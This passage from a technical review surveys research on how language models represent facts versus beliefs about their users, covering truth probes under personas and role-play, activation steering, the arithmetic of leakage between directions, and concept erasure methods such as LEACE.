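The hard version subtracts v whenever p is above a threshold. The soft version adds γ(p − 0.5)s. Here γ sets the strength, and s points from typical activations for personal questions towards those for factual ones. With γ = 3, the soft version adds 1.2s when p is 0.9. When p is 0.2, it subtracts 0.9s, which makes the model rely more on the history. The mixed version uses the hard rule above the threshold and the soft rule below it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with retrieved chats.

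| Correction | Personal questions answered correctly | Factual questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

The mixed version is useful in practice because it recovers the factual answers with almost no loss on the personal ones. But subtracting v from h(x, u) leaves h(x), the activation the model would have had without the history. The large gain therefore comes from switching the history off at that layer, and it isn't good evidence of entanglement. The probe may only have to recognize whether a question is about the user, and a simple text classifier that withheld the chats from factual questions might do as well. Soft steering, which comes closer to separating personal and factual information within one activation, recovered far less.

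The study shows that a chat history can greatly reduce a model's factual accuracy, at least under these instructions. It doesn't establish whether the model's representation of the facts changed.

### Conversations that reverse a truth probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a much larger change inside a model. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They attached each possible answer in turn and trained a linear probe on the activation at the word "yes" or "no" to tell which answer was factual. The margin for each question is the probe's score for the true answer minus its score for the false one. If "no" scores 4 and "yes" scores −3 on the vacuum question, the margin is 7. A negative margin means the probe scored the false answer as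 more factual.

#### The opposite-day control

A probe like this could be tracking the answer the model is supposed to give, because in ordinary conversation that is also the true answer. To separate the two, the researchers told the model it was opposite day and it should answer every question with the opposite of the true answer. They added two examples, including one where the model agreed that the Earth is larger than the sun. The probe's readings reversed, so it hadn't been tracking truth alone.

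They then trained a new probe on versions of each question with and without the opposite-day prompt, using the real facts as labels for both. A probe that tracked the expected answer would be wrong on half of these examples. All the results below held for this more robust probe.

#### Chakras and consciousness

The researchers next replayed two long conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe's margins stayed roughly the same for general science questions. For questions about the topic of the conversation, they became negative, meaning the probe now classified false answers as factual and true answers as not factual. The accuracy of the model's own answers followed the same pattern.

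| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness one, because people disagree about what a language model should say about its own consciousness. The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one.

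The shift also changed the effect of steering. Before the model answered, the researchers pushed its activations along a direction that normally makes it say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same push made it say "no" more often to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation didn't have this effect.

#### What the robust probe might be tracking

The opposite-day control rules out a probe that tracks what the model's current character says, but not one that tracks what the character believes. Someone playing opposite day says that the Earth is larger than the sun without believing it, while the chatbot in the chakra conversation makes its claims sincerely, as far as the text shows. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would therefore pass the control and still reverse in the chakra conversation.

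| What the probe tracks | Ordinary prompt | Opposite day | Chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The answer the model should give | Correct | Reversed | Reversed |
| What the current character holds true | Correct | Correct | Reversed |
| Observed with the robust probe | Correct | Correct | Reversed |

Other results from Lampinen and colleagues support the third row. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. Both sides' claims remain in the text throughout, so the readings didn't simply reflect whatever the conversation had asserted. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, which the model presented as fiction, barely changed the readings. When the model criticized its own earlier replies at the end of the chakra conversation,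 the readings moved part of the way back. The researchers interpret the changes as role-play and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changed.

If that is right, another direction might still encode the truth about chakras. Researchers could look for it by training a new probe on true and false answers from several such role-plays, labeled by factual accuracy, and testing it on a role-play about a different topic, such as astrology. If the new probe succeeded, the original probe would have only stopped tracking the facts. If it failed, that would be better evidence than the original probe's failure that the role had replaced the facts in the model's representations.

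The experiments also provide less evidence about the model's picture of its user than about the role the model takes on, because in both conversations the chatbot itself makes the unusual claims. To study the user's influence, researchers could have the user make those claims and the chatbot politely disagree.

### How much context, and about what

A one-line identity, a stored history and a long role-play give the model very different amounts and kinds of context, so the three studies look contradictory only if each is treated as a study of context in general. Two further experiments help fill the gap between the one-line identities and the role-plays.

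In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B in a single line to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They had trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements without a persona. On new uncontroversial statements, the probes stayed accurate under both personas, though the accuracy of one of the three types fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative one. The probes' estimates changed much more on contested claims. For claims that liberals usually endorse, a linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% with no persona, 98% with the liberal persona and well below 50% with the conservative one.

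So one line can be enough to reverse a probe's output on contested subjects, at least when it tells the model whom to play. Zhang and colleagues' line described the user, and they reported only an average over many questions. Adding "I am a conservative Republican" as the user's words before Kozlowski and colleagues' statements would show whether the results differ because of whose identity the line describes or because of which questions were chosen. Their probes read the activation just before the reply, so they may also partly reflect the answer the model was about to give.

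Playing a role doesn't always change a truth probe's scores this much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that an invisible ether carries light. With a detailed prompt, the model stayed in character on every question about its identity. Yet the false beliefs of the period scored only slightly higher on a truth probe than other falsehoods on the same subjects. The direction separating claims the character would accept from claims he would reject had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, no more than chance would produce.

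Extra training changed this somewhat. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training the model on a few hundred answers in character raised the score of the period's false beliefs by 0.05, and a more intensive form of character training raised it by 0.12. Both increases were smaller than a complete reversal would require.

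The Darwin prompts described a character, whereas the replayed conversations contained many turns in which the chatbot had already made the claims in question. That may be why the probe readings reversed for the claims about chakras but mostly didn't for Darwin's beliefs. The models and probes also differed, so this is only a guess.

| Context | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One line about the user | Average accuracy of truth probes | Steady |
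| One line giving the model a political role | Truth probes trained without the role | Mostly steady on ordinary facts, reversed on some contested claims |
| A description of a historical figure to play | Truth probe | Small shift towards the figure's false beliefs |
| Retrieved chat history | Answers | Many more factual errors |
| A long role-play | Truth probe trained without the role-play | Steady on general facts, reversed on the topic |

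Except for those on chat histories, these results are compatible with a simple account in which general facts stay readable along a fixed direction and claims closely connected with the role or conversation can move along it. The chat-history results don't clearly fit this account, because the questions were on topics similar to the user's chats and nobody ran a truth probe on them.

The experiments also didn't separate a question's topic from its difficulty. The general facts were unrelated to the conversation, but they were also easier. Gemma began with 99.0% accuracy on them, compared with 77.8% on chakras, so part of the contrast might come from how firmly it knew the facts. Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because a model that merely became unsure would drop towards 50%, and Gemma's accuracy on chakras dropped to 0%. But how firmly a model knows a fact could determine whether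 a conversation can change its representation of that fact. Asking very easy questions about chakras and hard questions about an unrelated subject, before and after the same conversation, would separate the effects of topic and difficulty.

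## Whether the user model can be edited without changing the facts

If a chatbot mistakes a retired nurse for a layperson, a researcher could push the model's activations along the direction for medical training until its replies suit a professional. But this might also change the model's guess about her nationality, or its answer about the capital of Australia. Editing tests the last of the five senses of "separate". Researchers have checked more carefully for damage to the model's picture of the user's other traits than for damage to its knowledge of facts.

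### What counts as a clean edit

A *clean edit* changes the trait it targets in the user model without changing the other traits or the answers to questions that don't depend on the user.

| Question put to the model after the nurse's edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Does this user have medical training? | Yes |
| What do beta blockers do? | In wording, but not in substance |
| Which country does this user live in? | No |
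| What is the capital of Australia? | No |
| How much education has this user had? | Probably |

The last row complicates the rule about other traits. Most nurses have studied for years after leaving school, so when an edit makes the model represent the user as a nurse, its estimate of her education can reasonably rise too. Researchers can avoid counting such inferences as leakage by checking traits the user has stated outright, such as her age.

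As with the probes for users of different identities, average accuracy is too coarse to show whether the facts changed, because gains and losses can cancel out. Researchers should instead count the answers that change, and compare that count with the number changed by a random vector of the same length. Deleting the whole user model might pass this test, but it would also erase the other traits. The hard correction for personalization errors had a similar weakness, because it removed the history's entire effect at one layer.

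### The arithmetic of leakage

Let u be the direction for the trait and f the direction from which the model reads a fact, both with length 1. Adding 8 units of u to an activation h changes the reading of the fact by

(h + 8u)·f − h·f = 8 × (u·f)

Since both directions have length 1, u·f is the cosine of the angle between them. If the cosine is 0.3, the reading moves by 2.4. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the reading would typically move by only about 0.13.

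The effect of a 2.4-unit change depends on how strongly the model favored its original answer. Suppose a positive score means "Canberra", a negative score means "Sydney", and the edit lowers the score.

| Score before | Probability of "Canberra" | Score after | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 3.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 1.6 | 83% |
| 2 | 88% | −0.4 | 40% |

Only the last answer flips. A benchmark of easy facts could miss this leak, so a good test includes questions the model barely gets right.

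A researcher who knows f can easily remove the overlap. The vector u − 0.3f has a dot product of 0 with f and 0.91 with u, so the edit loses only 9% of its effect on the trait. But a model may read different facts from many directions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, extend the calculation to many features at once. They define collateral damage as the average squared shift along all the directions an edit isn't meant to change:

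damage = E[(f·(h′ − h))²]

where h′ is the edited activation and the average is over the directions f. Three facts with cosines of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 would shift by 2.4, 0.8 and 0, for a damage of about 2.1. Nobody can list every feature, so the researchers estimate the damage from how activations vary on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on six benchmarks. Any measure that grows with the strength of an edit might do well on such a test, so this doesn't show that the formula identifies which facts suffer. It can give some features more weight than others, though, so a researcher could use it to protect facts while allowing the user's traits to move.

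### What later layers do with the edit

This arithmetic describes only the layer where the researcher makes the edit. The edit stays in the running sum, but it also changes what later layers add.

Those layers can cancel a leak. With f = (0, 1) and a cosine of 0.3, the edit adds about (7.6, 2.4). A layer that reads only the second number picks up the full 2.4, but one that also subtracts just under a third of the first number picks up nothing. A comparison can also cancel the leak. If the edit raises the scores of "Canberra" and "Sydney" by 2.4 each, a multiple-choice answer stays the same, although the model might now output "yes" to a separate question about either city.

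Later layers can also cause an edit to the user model to change the reading of a fact. Suppose the edit adds (8, 0), which is at right angles to f (cosine zero), and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second. The reading of the fact then moves by 4.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how well cosines predict side effects. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or the use of analogies, and had another language model score the replies on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant side effect. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

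The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these effects. One reason is that a cosine is the same in both directions, whereas the effects often weren't. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

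Ong and colleagues got better forecasts by including the later layers:

predicted effect = r·(Wv)

Here v is the steering vector and r is a probe for the other behaviour. The matrix W, estimated from runs without steering, predicts how a change at the edited layer will look four or five layers later. Among the largest predicted effects, this formula got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

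Factual accuracy wasn't among the 67 behaviours, so the 23% may not apply to facts. But researchers could use the same formula with a truth probe as r and a user direction as v. The study also suggests that facts could disappear indirectly, because a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. If telling the model that its user is an expert makes replies shorter, they may leave out facts that the model still represents correctly.

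### Rewriting one belief about the user

The most extensive editing results for user traits come from *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, which describes a learned method for compressing the model's answers about a user into 128 numbers. To change the model's picture of a user from male to female, the researchers averaged those numbers over users the model took for women, subtracted the average for users it took for men, and scaled the difference to length 1. They then wrote the result into the activations through the matrix B and asked the multiple-choice questions again. They tested 86 such changes across the 13 attributes, with 50 conversations for each.

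| Model | Learned user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The figures are the share of answers about the target attribute that flipped. Ordinary steering used the difference between average activations, without compression. The learned vector did better in all three models, but its advantage was much larger in Llama. Some attributes were easier to change than others. Answers about the user's trust in AI flipped at least 86% of the time in every model, while answers about the user's continent flipped only 18% of the time in Qwen.

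The edit's success also depends on the matrix that writes the vector back. When the researchers replaced that matrix with a random one and kept the same 128 numbers, the edit did worse for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama. Besides refusals, the edits changed parts of ordinary replies, such as which film the model recommended and who the main character of a story was.

However, the edits also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. In Llama, the 12 attributes that weren't being edited flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of these flips may be sound inferences, since income and education go together. Some follow from the geometry, because four of the attributes have directions with an average cosine of 0.91, so an 8-unit edit to one would move a reading along another by about 7.3. But only 12 of the 156 ordered pairs of attributes link two of those four. If every attribute counts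 equally, those pairs could explain at most 8 of the 37 percentage points.

All of this leakage is between user traits. The researchers didn't ask the edited models any factual questions, so the 37% doesn't measure whether the edits changed world knowledge.

That test is worth running because the edits are large. In Llama, the researchers tried strengths from 0.16 to 1.91 times the average length of an activation. For each change, they kept the strength that flipped the most answers, as long as no more than 15% of the replies became unreadable. Adding a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it makes the activation 1.41 times as long. RMSNorm then scales the result back down, which shrinks everything that was already in the activation by 29%, including any information about facts. Shrinking all the scores equally wouldn't change which answer comes first, but it would narrow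 the gaps between them, so a smaller leak could change the answer.

### Removing the effect of a demographic cue

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closest to testing whether editing one user trait also changes other traits or facts. They wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues. In one version, the user hinted at their race, gender or age, such as by mentioning Kwanzaa or saying "no cap". The other version kept the same topics but replaced the hints with neutral phrases. Every dialogue ended with a request for five films.

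#### Two cues at once

For each pair of dialogues, the researchers subtracted one activation from the other at the layers where patching had the most effect. The larger the difference, the more the recommended films tended to differ in plot. The correlation was highest, at 0.87, in Llama-3-8B for hints that the user was Asian. Hints that the user was White did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlation for those hints was at most 0.34.

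When a dialogue contained two kinds of hint, the internal differences came close to adding up. If v_A and v_B are the differences for each hint alone, the researchers fitted

v_AB ≈ α v_A + β v_B

to the difference for both together. For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, where exact addition would give 1 and 1. Across models and pairs of traits, the fit left 30% to 42% of the vector's length unexplained. Vectors from a different dialogue left about 90% unexplained, so the match was specific to each conversation.

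Both hints together changed the recommendations by 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects. If each hint alone changed the recommendations by 0.10, both together would change them by about 0.12 to 0.14 instead of 0.20. The list's fixed length may be part of the reason, because a film that matches the user's supposed age takes a place that could have gone to one matching their gender. If so, a model could store two traits separately even though each reduces the other's effect on its replies.

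#### Selective removal

Yan and colleagues then averaged the differences for one trait, took out the part along the other trait, and removed the resulting direction from the activations:

h̃ = h − α(h·v)v

where v has length 1. At α = 1 this is ordinary projection removal. At α = 5, the highest strength they tried, a component of 3 becomes −12, so the method pushes hard in the opposite direction.

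They tested 18 combinations of model, pair of traits and target. In seven, films associated with the target trait became significantly less common, and in three of those, the other trait's films were unaffected. The table shows how the share of recommended films changed in those three and in some of the less selective cases.

| Model and hints | Trait removed | Films linked to that trait | Films linked to the other trait |
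|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, race and gender | Gender | −0.169 | +0.004 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Gender | −0.039 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3-8B, race and gender | Race | −0.030 | +0.002 |
| Mistral-7B, gender and age | Age | −0.024 | +0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B, race and age | Race | −0.130 | −0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B, gender and age | Gender | −0.030 | −0.128 |

The result in the first row is impressive, with almost one fewer gender-linked film in each list of five and practically no change for race. In the fourth row, the other trait's films became more common, which is consistent with films competing for places in the list. In Qwen3-8B, removing either trait reduced the films linked to both, and in the last row the unintended effect was four times the intended one.

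#### The check on knowledge

The researchers also gave the edited models 500 MMLU questions from five subjects. At α = 1, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three questions. At α = 5, Qwen3-8B had the largest drop, 2.8 points. Llama and Mistral stayed within 0.6 points at every strength.

The figures for α = 1 are less reassuring than they look, because the edit often did very little at that strength. The target's films became significantly less common in only three of the 18 combinations, and in Mistral the drop was just 0.009, compared with 0.169 at α = 5. Mistral at α = 5 is better evidence, because its recommendations changed greatly and selectively while its MMLU accuracy barely changed.

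Even so, this is a limited test of world knowledge. The edit could have changed many more answers in both directions and still produced a net loss of three questions. The exam questions also came without the dialogues, so there were no hints about a user for the edit to remove. Asking the same questions at the end of the dialogues would show whether the edit leaves facts intact while it changes the model's response to a particular person. Qwen's score also rose by 10 points when the researchers only told it to ignore demographics. They attribute that gain to the format of the prompt, so small differences on this test may not reflect knowledge.

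The edit also may not have changed a user model. A language model could recommend films about Black culture because the user mentioned Kwanzaa, without inferring anything about the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these two explanations. A version in which the user describes a friend's Kwanzaa celebration would help, like the comparison between owning a Rolls-Royce and having a friend who owns one.

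### Erasing a trait from every linear probe

Removing one direction doesn't guarantee that a trait is gone. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a trait is undetectable to linear classifiers exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the trait. No linear classifier can then do better, on any standard (convex) loss, than one that ignores the activation. Their method meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations.

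The four users from the earlier toy example show the difference from projection removal.

| User's stated capital | Original | Projection removal, average added back | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | (5, 2) | (3.25, 0.25) | (3, 0.5) |
| Sydney | (3, 4) | (1.25, 2.25) | (1, 2.5) |
| Canberra | (1, −1) | (2.75, 0.75) | (3, 0.5) |
| Canberra | (−1, 1) | (0.75, 2.75) | (1, 2.5) |

After projection removal, the two groups still have different averages, and a new probe could classify three of the four users correctly. LEACE subtracts (2, 1.5) from the Sydney users and adds it to the Canberra users, so both groups average (2, 1.5). Here the groups become identical, but in general only their averages match. LEACE also changes each user's formality slightly, because the difference in average formality would otherwise reveal which users are in the Sydney group.

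The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the method. Suppose that after erasure, experts' activations are −1 or 1 equally often and novices' are always 0. Both groups average 0, but anything that responds to the absolute value can tell them apart. The later layers of a transformer could do this because they aren't linear. Yan and colleagues didn't check whether a probe could still detect the trait after they removed it, and they suggest trying LEACE as a stronger method.

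#### When the trait and the fact are correlated

Erasing a user trait from a model can also damage facts that are correlated with it. Suppose 80% of experts' claims are true but only 50% of novices' claims are, and the model's truth score is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Experts then average 0.8 and novices 0.5, so the score partly predicts expertise. To equalize the averages without weakening the signal for truth, the edit has to lower the score of every expert's claim by 0.3. A true claim then scores 1 from a novice but 0.7 from an expert, so its score now depends on the user, which a clean edit is supposed to avoid.

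He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict arises whenever the trait and the fact are correlated. An eraser that equalizes the overall averages must then either lose the linear signal for the fact or leave the trait readable among cases where the fact is the same. Their alternative equalizes the averages separately for each value of the fact. In the example, experts and novices would have the same average among true claims and the same average among false ones. The truth score would still be weak evidence of expertise, but only because experts are right more often.

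He and colleagues tested the method on models that process images. On chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is strongly associated with a collapsed lung, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. Nobody has shown that it works as well for users and facts in a language model. The conflict disappears when the trait and the fact are uncorrelated, which is another reason to write the same true and false claims for every kind of user.

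### Factual accuracy under other edits

Other editing studies give some idea of how much knowledge an edit usually puts at risk, though most of them changed the model's own behaviour, not its picture of the user. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested steered models on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The largest change in accuracy was typically below 5 percentage points, but in one case reached 12.3. Ablating a single opinion head, an edit closer to the user model, lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points.

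How much an edit harms a model's other abilities can depend on both the trait and the method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B separately towards honesty and compassion. One method lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points when steering for honesty but largely preserved its abilities when steering for compassion. The paper attributes the loss to the method, which decides token by token whether to intervene and misclassified neutral text as needing correction. The loss therefore may not mean that honesty is more closely tied to the model's factual knowledge. A tool that corrects the user model only when it seems wrong could make a similar error.

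*Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) wrote users' preferences into a model's weights. Scores on reasoning tests and on two sets of factual questions, BoolQ and NaturalQuestions, stayed close to their earlier levels. That is encouraging, but a user's preference is easier to separate from the facts than a user's mistaken belief about them. Editing what the model represents about a user's taste in cooking needn't involve anything it represents about Australia.

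### The reverse test

A full test of separate editing would also change a fact and check whether the user model changed. No published experiment appears to have done this. The nearest work examines ROME, a method that rewrites a single fact in a model's weights. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) checked whether models could use the new fact to answer related questions. Average accuracy on those questions, which don't involve a user, rose from 57.1% to 59.2%. Two of the ten edits improved accuracy, three reduced it and five made no difference.

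In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered models away from making things up. One form of this steering caused large changes in implicit bias and political views in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. But these changes were measured in the models' own answers, and the views the models attributed to their users might have stayed the same.

A researcher could run the reverse test by editing a model to treat Sydney as the capital of Australia and then presenting it with three users.

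| User | Should stay the same | Should change |
|---|---|---|
| Says the capital is Canberra | What the model takes the user to believe | Its estimate of the user's knowledge of geography, which should fall |
| Says the capital is Sydney | What the model takes the user to believe | The same estimate, which should rise |
| Asks about a broken printer | Everything about the user | Nothing |

The first two users matter because a sound model should revise its opinion of people when its view of the facts changes, as it would after consulting a field guide about the mushroom. Leakage would be any change for the third user, or in what the model takes either of the first two to believe. The experiments on opinion heads and on stories about mistaken characters suggest that the edit would leave the model's record of these beliefs unchanged, because the models seemed to store a reference to words in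 the text rather than a separate copy of the answer. If the reading for the first user moved from Canberra to Sydney anyway, that would be good evidence that the model's record of the user's belief depends on its own record of the fact.
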